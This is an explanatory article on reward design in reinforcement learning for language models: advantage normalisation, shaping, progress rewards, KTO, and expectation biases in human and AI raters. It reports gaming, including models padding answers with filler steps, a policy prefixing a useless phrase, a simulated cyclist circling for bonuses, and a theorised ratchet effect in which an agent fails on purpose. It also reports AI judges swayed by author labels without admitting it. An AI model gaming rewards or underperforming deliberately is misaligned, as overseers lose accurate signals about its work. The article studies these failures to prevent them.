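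The grader checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same weight as a sound solution. Suppose a model can work out a four-option question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise. It is right 32.5% of the time, and more than two-thirds of those right answers are guesses. Any method that grades only final answers reinforces lucky guesses, but dividing by the spread of rewards reinforces them most when few responses are right.

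Wang and colleagues argue that this also affects ordinary maths training, because 56% of the problems in their training set have answers from a limited range. That figure overstates the danger because it includes problems whose answers are whole numbers from −100 to 100, where a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time. Across the whole set, their estimates imply that a random guess is right about 1.5% of the time. Always answering "2" does slightly better, at 2.7%.

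Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success an advantage of 1 and sets the failures' advantages so that the group adds up to zero. They trained models on this maths set and tested them on eight benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks for the smaller model have only a few possible answers per question:

| Method | Divides by group spread? | Few possible answers, 0.5B model | All eight, 0.5B model | All eight, 3B model |
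|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 38.5 | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | 38.6 | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| Leave-one-out | No | 39.5 | 34.8 | 43.1 |
| DAPO | Yes | 42.8 | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| SignBalance | No | 43.1 | 36.6 | 43.8 |

*(Average accuracy in %; the 3-billion-parameter model had a different set of eight benchmarks.)*

Dividing by the spread of rewards is probably not the main problem. Dr. GRPO removes the division but scored almost exactly the same as GRPO, even on the benchmarks with few possible answers. On those benchmarks, DAPO did nearly as well as SignBalance even though it keeps the division.

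SignBalance changes the weight on rare failures as well as rare successes. A lone failure among 16 responses gets an advantage of −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. In large groups, SignBalance weights each problem by 1/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the weight is about 1 when p is 5% and 20 when p is 95%. Its gains may therefore come from the heavy weight on problems the model already solves almost every time.

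### When every answer ties on correctness

Developers often add a small secondary reward, such as a penalty for length. Dividing by the spread of rewards can make this reward affect learning far more than its size suggests.

Suppose each long answer loses 0.001 points. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the spread is about 0.5, so after the division the penalty is worth 0.002, while being right is worth 2. If instead all eight answers are right, four short and four long, the rewards are 1 and 0.999, with a spread of 0.0005. The short answers then get +1 and the long ones −1, just as they would if the long answers were wrong.

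Making the penalty ten times smaller would not help, because the spread would shrink by the same factor. The only protection is the tiny constant that most code adds to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. Without the division, the advantages in the tied group would be ±0.0005, and correctness would still dominate training.

Ties become more common as the model improves. All eight answers are right in 0.4% of groups at a success rate of 50%, and in 66% of groups at 95%. The length penalty therefore gains influence late in training. Groups of eight wrong answers also tie, and from these the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Dividing by the batch's spread instead of the group's protects against both effects, as long as the batch contains enough groups with both right and wrong answers.

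Random differences in partial credit can dominate learning in the same way. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trains agents to operate computers, with 16 attempts per task and rewards between 0 and 1 for partial progress. It does not divide by the spread of rewards because doing so amplifies noise when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, and because the rewards are already on a fixed scale.

### Reasons to keep it

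Dividing by the spread makes the size of updates more predictable. The squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards then add up to the number of responses, whatever the reward's units, so a task scored out of 100 can't outweigh one scored out of 1 just because its scale is larger. Decugis and colleagues call the division unstable because a small spread can produce very large updates, but pass/fail rewards limit the advantage to at most 3.87 in a group of 16 responses.

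Extra weight on rare successes may also be useful, because when a model almost always fails a problem, its one success may be the only example of a method that works. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one could not affect another. Some of the gain may also have come from larger steps, since the spread of pass/fail rewards is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

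Dividing by the spread of rewards is an imprecise way to favour hard problems because it gives very easy ones the same extra weight. Multiplying each advantage by the group's failure rate, for example, would favour only the hard ones.

### Comparisons in language-model training

In direct comparisons, dividing by the spread of rewards has made little difference. *Magistral* (2025) compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the minibatch's spread and not dividing, and found no significant effect on test performance or on how quickly responses got longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared group division, batch division and no division while developing its ScaleRL recipe, and adopted batch division because it was theoretically sound and "marginally better".

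*Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, describes another argument for batch scaling, which is that comparing answers only within one prompt can make a model more likely to exploit flaws in the reward, especially when its answers are very similar. The comparisons above do not test this.

The small differences are not surprising for pass/fail tasks. For success rates between 20% and 80%, dividing by the spread multiplies a problem's weight by only 2 to 2.5, and Adam largely cancels any factor that all problems share. Learning also transfers between problems. In Decugis and colleagues' software experiments, success rates rose from 44% to 74% on training tasks and from 44% to 77% on tasks the model had never trained on. If most improvement comes from transfer, the exact weight on each problem matters less.

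Stronger reweighting can have larger effects. Decugis and colleagues started from Dr. GRPO and multiplied each advantage by the group's failure rate. They measured success with one attempt and with 100, where one right answer is enough:

| Model and test | Dr. GRPO | Extra weight on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, programming, one attempt | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| 7B, programming, 100 attempts | 62.5% | 66.0% |
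| 32B, programming, one attempt | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| 32B, programming, 100 attempts | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024, one attempt | 58.4% | 41.2% |

The extra weight on hard problems helped the smaller model but not the larger one on programming, and it greatly reduced the larger model's score on AIME, whose problems were outside that model's training data. In the software experiments, doubling the number of attempts cut the share of unsolved tasks by about 24% before training, 21% after training with Dr. GRPO, and 24% after training with the extra weight.

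These runs used Dr. GRPO as the comparison, so they don't test GRPO's division directly. They suggest that the best weighting changes during training. Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, first favours hard problems, then shifts towards easier ones as the model's average success rate rises. It also gives failures more weight when entropy falls too low. FADE scored highest on the programming test at both model sizes, whether the model had one attempt or 100.

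## What changes when the prediction is part of the reward itself?

An expectation-relative reward measures how much better the policy performs than predicted. The best policy stays the same if the prediction depends only on a task that the policy can't choose, but it can change if the policy's choices determine which prediction is used.

Suppose an agent can work on either of two tasks. It succeeds at task A 90% of the time, and the predictor's estimate is correct at 0.9. It succeeds at task B 50% of the time, but the predictor's estimate is 0.2. The average relative reward is 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so training steers the agent towards B, where it fails five times as often.

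A task's average relative reward is the amount by which the predictor underestimates its average reward. If every prediction were exact, this would be zero for every task, and the agent would have no reason to prefer task A. When a critic's prediction replaces the reward, policies drift towards actions the critic overrates. Here the trainer subtracts the prediction from the reward, so policies drift towards whatever the predictor underrates.

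An ordinary baseline for the choice of task is a prediction made before the choice. If that prediction is 0.7, choosing A gets an average weight of +0.2 and choosing B gets −0.2, which preserves the true difference of 0.4. The predictions for A and B are baselines only for what the agent does after choosing.

In standard maths training, the trainer picks the prompts, so the policy doesn't have this choice. An agent that selects its own subtasks does, and so does a model whose opening sentences affect the prediction.

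### When good performance raises the next target

A policy may also affect future predictions through its current performance. Suppose the target in each round is the performance in the previous round. If performance over three rounds is x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the first target is p, the total reward is

(x₁ − p) + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) = x₃ − p

If each round's reward is performance minus a target, and the target is the previous round's performance, the undiscounted total depends only on the first target and the last round's performance. With a discount factor γ and no final round, an extra point of performance adds 1 to the current reward and subtracts γ, after discounting, from the next. At γ = 0.9 the net gain is 0.1 points, so an agent may hold back if good work takes even slight effort. If the target moves only halfway towards the latest performance each round, the net gain is still only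 0.18 points.

If the trainer rewards beating the target but doesn't penalise missing it, an agent can earn more reward by failing on purpose. Starting from a target of 0.5, an agent that always performs at 0.9 earns 0.4 once and then nothing, while one that alternates between 0 and 0.9 earns 0.9 every second round.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that must weigh the reward for performing well now against facing harder targets later. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments where employers could respond to workers' high output by demanding more or paying less. The effects nearly disappeared when there was competition in the labour market.

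The ratchet effect is a theoretical prediction for language models, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. Trainers usually revise the predictor between updates, and the return from one episode doesn't include rewards from later updates. The policy therefore gets no credit for holding back to keep future targets low. It could get such credit in a long episode with many tasks, if the target were adjusted during the episode to match its recent results.

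### Why differences in a fixed prediction are safe

Trainers often want to reward progress before a task is finished. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to do this without changing the goal in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, adds this payment to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any fixed function of the state, such as a prediction of success. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

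γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The prediction for each intermediate state is added when the policy enters that state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the prediction Φ is zero in every final state, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy can't change that term, so the prediction can be badly wrong without changing which policy is best.

Applied to the two tasks, with a prediction of 0.7 before the choice and no discounting, shaping gives these average payments:

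| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| On choosing the task | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| On finishing, including the real reward | 0 | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The expectation-relative reward consists only of the second row. The low prediction for B raises the agent's reward when it finishes, but shaping lowers its reward by the same amount when it arrives at B.

Rewarding only gains also breaks the cancellation. In a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns a net 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. Going back and forth therefore earns 1 point per cycle, and with no discounting the bicycle gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. If each move back also subtracts the 3 points, the cycle loses 2 points, as it did without the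 bonus.

This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted by Klassen, which rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A language model rewarded only for increases in predicted success would presumably have a similar incentive to make mistakes and then fix them.

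A fixed potential can still speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for simple algorithms that learn action values, shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as starting the learner with different value estimates.

The critic's temporal-difference error is also a shaped reward, with the critic's value prediction as the potential. This is why its predictions for later states cancel in GAE at λ = 1.

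### What fails when the prediction changes

Most predictors change during training, so the cancellation depends on which version the trainer uses. Suppose the predictor rates a state 0.5 when the policy arrives, and an update to the predictor lowers the rating to 0.2 before the policy leaves. If the trainer adds 0.5 on arrival and subtracts 0.2 on departure, the policy keeps 0.3 points it did not earn.

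Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the payments still cancel when the predictor changes during training, if the trainer uses the same version for the arrival and departure predictions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. But in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns that the result does not cover stored data when the trainer recomputes the arrival prediction but keeps the old departure prediction. The guarantee for the original task also doesn't follow automatically if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates. Freezing the predictor while scoring a batch of answers avoids mixing versions within an answer.

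A potential that depends on the action can change the optimal policy. An earlier method learned such a potential from an adviser's rewards during training, and its developers claimed that starting the potential at zero would prevent this change. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in the proof and confirmed in experiments that the method could change the optimal policy. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential rather than its initial value of zero. This sum differs between actions, so it can change their ranking.

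Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but it stopped good advice from speeding up learning. They recommend leaving the reward unchanged and nudging the agent's choices towards the advice early in training, then reducing the nudge to zero.

### Rewarding a language model for progress

For a language model, a natural step reward is the change in predicted success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measured the chance of success under a separate model called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. The weight on a step is

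Q^π + α · A^μ

Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the balance between them.

Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing. The weight would be (1 + α) times the policy's ordinary advantage, plus a term that depends only on the state and so cancels on average. A separate prover would also add nothing if each step got credit for all later progress, because the progress rewards would add up to the final grade minus the prover's initial prediction. The method has an effect because it credits each step only with the progress made in that step. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and a prover that ranks steps very differently from the policy could misdirect training.

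The best prover has intermediate strength. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 5% chance of success and another with 20%. A prover that gets four attempts and succeeds if any of them is right has chances of 18.5% and 59%, so it separates the steps more clearly. With 100 attempts, it would almost always succeed after either step, and the difference would shrink to 0.6 percentage points.

In training runs with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon outperformed it.

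Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step for the prover's chance of success after it, instead of for how much the step changed that chance. The policy learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and often got the answer wrong. If a strong prover has a 90% chance of success both before and after this step, the step gets a reward of 0.9 even though it makes no progress.

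In theory, rewarding the level and rewarding the change should give the same average update. They differ only by the prover's chance of success before the step, which is an ordinary baseline error because the policy has not yet chosen the step. But the level is never negative, so rewarding it tends to reinforce whatever the policy samples. The runs that rewarded the level became stuck, much as bandit policies did with a low baseline.

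### What progress rewards cost

Estimating progress can take a lot of computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated progress by stopping each answer at five points and sampling four continuations from each point. These continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, GRPO with outcome rewards alone made 584 updates, compared with 50 for the progress reward.

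For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result depended on what the comparison held equal:

| Held equal | Progress reward's accuracy compared with plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

With one continuation per point, the progress reward was still 6.8 points behind when both methods used the same number of tokens. It was 2.2 points behind when both methods ran for as long as the progress reward took to use up its tokens.

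These results are compatible with those of Setlur and colleagues. Singh and colleagues measured progress from the policy's own continuations, which should reduce noise but not change the average direction of training. A fixed prover can add different information, and a network trained to predict its progress doesn't need fresh continuations for every answer. But the sixfold reduction in samples excludes the continuations used to train that network, so it isn't a sixfold reduction in computation.

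In another of their experiments, giving the progress reward a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points even with the same number of updates. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12% although the updates still pointed almost exactly in the direction of an independent estimate. A progress estimate can therefore pass a test of its direction and still lead to a bad policy.

### Padding answers to collect step rewards

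Other step rewards score whether each step looks correct, without subtracting an earlier score. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to the reward for a right answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to add dozens of useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. The scorer gave some of these steps only 0.12 or 0.13, but 42 steps at 0.12 total 5.04 points, more than the 5 points for a right answer.

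Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lower the total reward but not raise it. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, the reverse of a progress reward. The rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score plus the reward for correctness, so padding can't raise the total.

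| Reward | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness and raw step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

*(MATH benchmark; the figures for raw step scores are from the first of five passes through the data, because performance later became worse.)*

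The repairs mainly prevent the damage. Using both improves results by about one point over rewarding correctness alone, and for the strongest 7-billion-parameter model tested, the gain on its most likely answer was 0.2 points. Delta lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because the total for a complete answer includes the score of its first step, which the policy writes. But that score is at most 1, so it can't make a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

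*ScalePRM* (2025) later found the same kind of padding. Its reward was a weighted sum of the average step score (40%) and a verdict on the whole answer (60%). Both the reward and the number of steps rose throughout training. Averaging doesn't prevent padding, since a wrong step lowers the average by 0.2 in a five-step answer but only by 0.05 in one with 20 steps.

Developers can also train models without step rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning without a model that scores steps.

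*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to whole answers under GRPO, using a reasoning-quality score as the potential. The empty answer scores zero, so the shaping rewards add up to a bonus equal to the finished answer's score. The paper says this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that guarantee requires the final potential to be the same for every answer, and here it varies with the reasoning score. If the bonus is small, right answers still get more reward than wrong ones, but training also favours the right answers with the highest reasoning scores.

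### Rewards measured against a reference response

In RLHF, a trainer can compare each response's reward r with the reward r_ref of a reference response to the same prompt. Subtracting r_ref is harmless by itself if the policy can't influence r_ref. Two methods also apply a nonlinear function to the difference, which makes errors in r_ref matter.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses log σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, where σ is the sigmoid function. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference responses. For each reference, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Both curves flatten for responses far above the reference, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score. This should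 reduce the incentive to exploit flaws in the reward model.

The table shows how much a one-point improvement in r is worth when the response starts at the correct reference level:

| Reference used | With the sigmoid | With the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points too low | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 4 points too high | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If the reference is too low, both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid almost stop rewarding improvement. If it is too high, the sigmoid again rewards improvement only a little, while the log-sigmoid adds nearly a full point of reward for each point the score improves and no longer limits high scores. The error changes how much the policy gains from improving on different prompts, but not which response to a single prompt has the highest reward.

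*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* tested the two parts of its method separately on a helpfulness task. Neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid improved the model on its own. The log-sigmoid test used zero as the reference for every prompt, so it supports the claim that the log-sigmoid needs a suitable reference for each prompt, but it does not measure the effects of references that are too high or too low.

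### KTO's reference point

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a model on human judgements using a reference point and no separate reward model. It draws on prospect theory, in which people value an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, gives a person's current wealth as an example of a reference point.

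KTO needs only a label saying whether each response is desirable. Its reward is r = log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely the policy is than a reference model to give the response. Leaving out scale factors, the loss is

1 − σ(r − z₀) for a desirable response

1 − σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable response

KTO training raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. Its reference point, z₀, estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. According to *SLIME* (2026), KTO computes this estimate from mismatched outputs within the training batch.

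An error in z₀ changes how much each example counts but, unlike a bad baseline, can't reverse the direction of a single sample's update. Each example's weight is σ(r − z₀) · (1 − σ(r − z₀)), which is 0.25 when r equals z₀ and 0.018 when they differ by 4 in either direction. A badly wrong reference point therefore makes training nearly ignore examples that should have had the most influence.

*KTO* (2024) holds the reference point z₀ fixed during each update, so the policy gets no direct credit for moving it, although z₀ changes as the policy changes. If the gradient also passed through z₀, training could reduce the loss on desirable responses by lowering z₀, without making those responses more likely.

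*SLIME* reports that KTO has matched or exceeded direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of responses. Such comparisons test KTO as a whole, so they don't show how much errors in z₀ matter. They also don't show that z₀ matches human expectations, since KTO calculates it from the probabilities of two models and doesn't measure what the raters expected.

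## Do human raters judge behaviour against what they expected?

They sometimes do, but expectations can push a rating in either direction. In contrast, a rater scores behaviour against the expectation, so high expectations lower the rating. In assimilation, the expectation pulls the rating towards itself, so high expectations raise it. One simple formula covers both:

rating = q + k · (e − q)

Here q is the quality of the behaviour, e is the quality the rater expected, and k is negative for contrast and positive for assimilation. Suppose a proof deserves 7 out of 10. With k = −0.5, a rater who expected a 5 gives it 8, and a rater who expected a 9 gives it 6. With k = 0.5, the two scores swap.

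### Rewarding a dog that used to be worse

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence of contrast in training by human feedback. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog started out bad, alright or good at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path.

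After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 for punishment and 50 for reward, with 0 for doing nothing. The dog was not really learning, because its behaviour followed a script. For two episodes it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the alright path. All the workers therefore scored the same first step of that episode:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
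|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. But their scores did not fall steadily as the dog's earlier behaviour got better. Only the bad condition differed significantly from the others, and the alright dog got a lower average than the good one. If workers had scored exactly how much the dog improved, the alright dog would have received about zero and the good dog the lowest score. Perhaps workers disliked the detour because it was slow, and forgave it only when it replaced something worse.

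Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as a learner improves, but trainers would also give less as they got tired. Fatigue can't easily explain this result, since everyone scored the step at the same point, the start of the third episode.

The contrast may have been deliberate, since a teacher can sensibly praise a half-right action while the learner is doing badly, then stop praising it once the learner can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a useful training strategy and designed a learning algorithm, COACH, to take advantage of it.

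A description alone can also produce contrast, as Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found with 140 people who planned a trip using a chatbot. A trained person secretly typed the chatbot's replies. Most participants first read that the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and the person typing didn't know which description they had seen. Participants answered on five-point scales:

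| | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Both groups found the bot more usable than they had expected, so the participants who gave the lower rating in the right-hand column were less pleasantly surprised rather than disappointed. Describing the bot as warm had the opposite effect. People were more willing to cooperate with it, although their ratings of its warmth after the task did not differ significantly.

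### When a better description earns a better rating

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found assimilation by varying a model's true and described capability independently. Each of 162 participants used one of six models, three GPT and three Claude, after seeing a landing page that gave a model's name, release year and capability scores. For two-thirds of the participants, the page described a stronger or weaker model from the same family instead.

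Participants rated the model before and after three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Their average ratings before use were:

| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

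With use, people who had read the flattering description lowered their ratings, and those who had read the unflattering one raised theirs. The gap between the groups, which started at 0.25 points on the five-point scale and 0.67 on the seven-point scale, narrowed but did not close. The paper tests the gap for statistical significance before use, but not after.

Two-thirds of the people who read a flattering description used the weakest model in a family, while two-thirds of those who read an unflattering one used the strongest. The models with flattering descriptions still got higher ratings, so the raw gap in ratings probably understates how strongly the descriptions affected people.

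The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which rose with the model's true capability. GPT-5 graded this work, and its scores correlated with human graders' scores at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the correlation between human graders, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The same participants also showed signs of contrast. After each task, they rated whether the model had fallen short of (1), met (2) or exceeded (3) their expectations. On the acronym task, the average was 2.37 after an unflattering description and 2.06 after a flattering one. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. The effect a developer measures can therefore depend on the question, with contrast more likely when raters are asked whether a model was better than expected and assimilation more likely when they are asked how intelligent it is.

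People rated a whole model based on their impressions after a session of use, whereas RLHF usually asks them to compare unlabelled responses. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but their experiment didn't test that extension. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they cite, hides the models' names in its standard comparisons until after the vote.

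In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to rating individual responses. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, they used introductory statements to raise or lower judges' expectations before the judges scored a suggestion. Both people and language models gave higher scores to suggestions of equal quality when they expected them to be better. The distortion grew with the gap between expected and actual quality, as the formula predicts for any fixed k.

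An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 2023, *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* reported that people who perceived a caring motive in a chatbot rated its performance higher than other participants did, although everyone used the same system. Because this comparison groups people by what they perceived, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

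### Who wrote this?

Labels that name a text's author are a simple way to change expectations. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull anecdote in 99 styles. They paired 30 of these pieces with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. For each pair, 556 people and 13 language models chose the passage that better matched the style. Some judges saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped. They chose the AI-written passage this often:

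| Labels | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. Each figure combines the penalty for an AI label with the bonus for a human one, because every labelled pair contained both. The AI judges showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain their result.

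A clear rule may protect people from this bias. One exercise was to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. AI judges chose this version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% with swapped ones. People chose it 39% of the time with true labels and 18% with swapped ones. The human percentages come from 31 and 33 people, so they are weak evidence that people checked whether the text followed the rule instead of relying on the label.

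People may also care about human authorship for its own sake, in which case a label changes more than the quality they expect. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people and AI judges both trusted the same information more when a label attributed it to a human. Eye tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. The researchers warn that models trained on human preferences may learn to rely on labels too.

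Authorship labels can raise some scores and lower others. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024), in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, had 68 students score film synopses from 0 to 4 on several qualities. People wrote half of the synopses, and BART-large, a small language model, wrote the other half. In the main test, the students knew that the set was mixed but not who had written which synopsis. Telling them lowered the overall score of the AI synopses by 6% and hardly changed that of the human ones.

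In another version, Marco and colleagues told students that AI had written all the synopses. Readability scores fell by 8% for the AI synopses and 6% for the human ones, which is consistent with assimilation if students expected clumsy prose. Creativity scores rose by 22% and 21%, respectively. Marco and colleagues suggest that students were impressed because the work was better than they expected from a machine, which would be a contrast effect. This explanation is a guess because the study did not measure expectations, but students may well have been judging how creative the synopses were for an AI.

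### Expectations in AI judges

Language models now do much of the grading that people used to do. Developers can accidentally give them expectations about a response by mentioning in the grading prompt who wrote it, when it was written or how an earlier draft scored.

Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used 192,000 evaluations to test how earlier scores affect later ones. They gave LLM judges a response alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with data that included its previous score. Including the previous score moved the new score towards it. When a system asks a model to improve its answer repeatedly, a weak first draft can therefore lower the score of a much better second one.

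*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash preferred responses labelled as new to ones labelled as old. The models also favoured expert authors over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown authors. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges again favoured responses labelled as human, but they almost never mentioned the label in their explanations, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to detect this bias.

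Haverals and Martin found that judges' explanations could change to fit the label. In a larger test with 14 AI judges, swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of paired evaluations. One judge praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the text was correctly labelled, but criticised them as excessive when it was labelled as AI.

AI judges can also show contrast. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models rate how relevant each document in a series was to a search. The models tended to score later documents lower if earlier ones had been highly relevant, and higher if they had not. These models are old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

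In most of these experiments, whether judgements moved towards the expectation (assimilation) or away from it (contrast) depended on where the expectation came from. Examples of earlier behaviour or earlier documents produced contrast, perhaps because they gave the judge something concrete to compare with. Statements about the item itself, such as a label or a previous score, mostly produced assimilation, though Khadpe and colleagues got contrast from a one-line description.

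### Experiments in which expectations had little effect

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bad first impression of an AI system changes how people treat its later output. They had 2,784 people check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

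The early figures had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong figures or rejected right ones. With so many participants, a large effect would probably have shown up. But the task had right answers and asked people to accept or correct figures, which leaves less room for expectations to affect their judgement than scoring quality does. People also had to notice the early errors to form a bad impression. Across the task, they caught about 80% of misspelt numbers and figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

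Annotators' general attitudes to AI did matter. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. Three examples may be too few to change the expectations people bring to a task, although the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, raised expectations successfully but saw no reliable change in later ratings. Each of 28 students used the same computer mouse under three descriptions: ordinary, assisted by predictive AI, and assisted by AI that read signals from the body. The AI descriptions raised expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. The students' speed and accuracy stayed about the same, and so did their ratings of how demanding the task was.

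Participants rated the ordinary mouse 83 out of 100 for usability and the supposed body-sensing one 73. A contrast effect would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference was significant in one statistical test and not in another that suited the data better. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. People also know well what using a mouse is like, so a description may have little influence on their judgement.

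### What comparison and blinding remove

Side-by-side comparison removes the part of an expectation that both responses share. Applying the formula to two responses and subtracting gives

difference in ratings = (1 − k) · (q₁ − q₂) + k · (e₁ − e₂)

If the rater expects the same of both responses, the last term is zero. The better response is still rated higher as long as k is below 1, though contrast widens the gap between the ratings and assimilation narrows it. If the expectations differ, the worse response can be rated higher. For example, suppose two proofs are worth 7 and 6, and k = 0.5. A rater who expects a 5 from the first proof's author and a 9 from the second's will rate the proofs 6 and 7.5.

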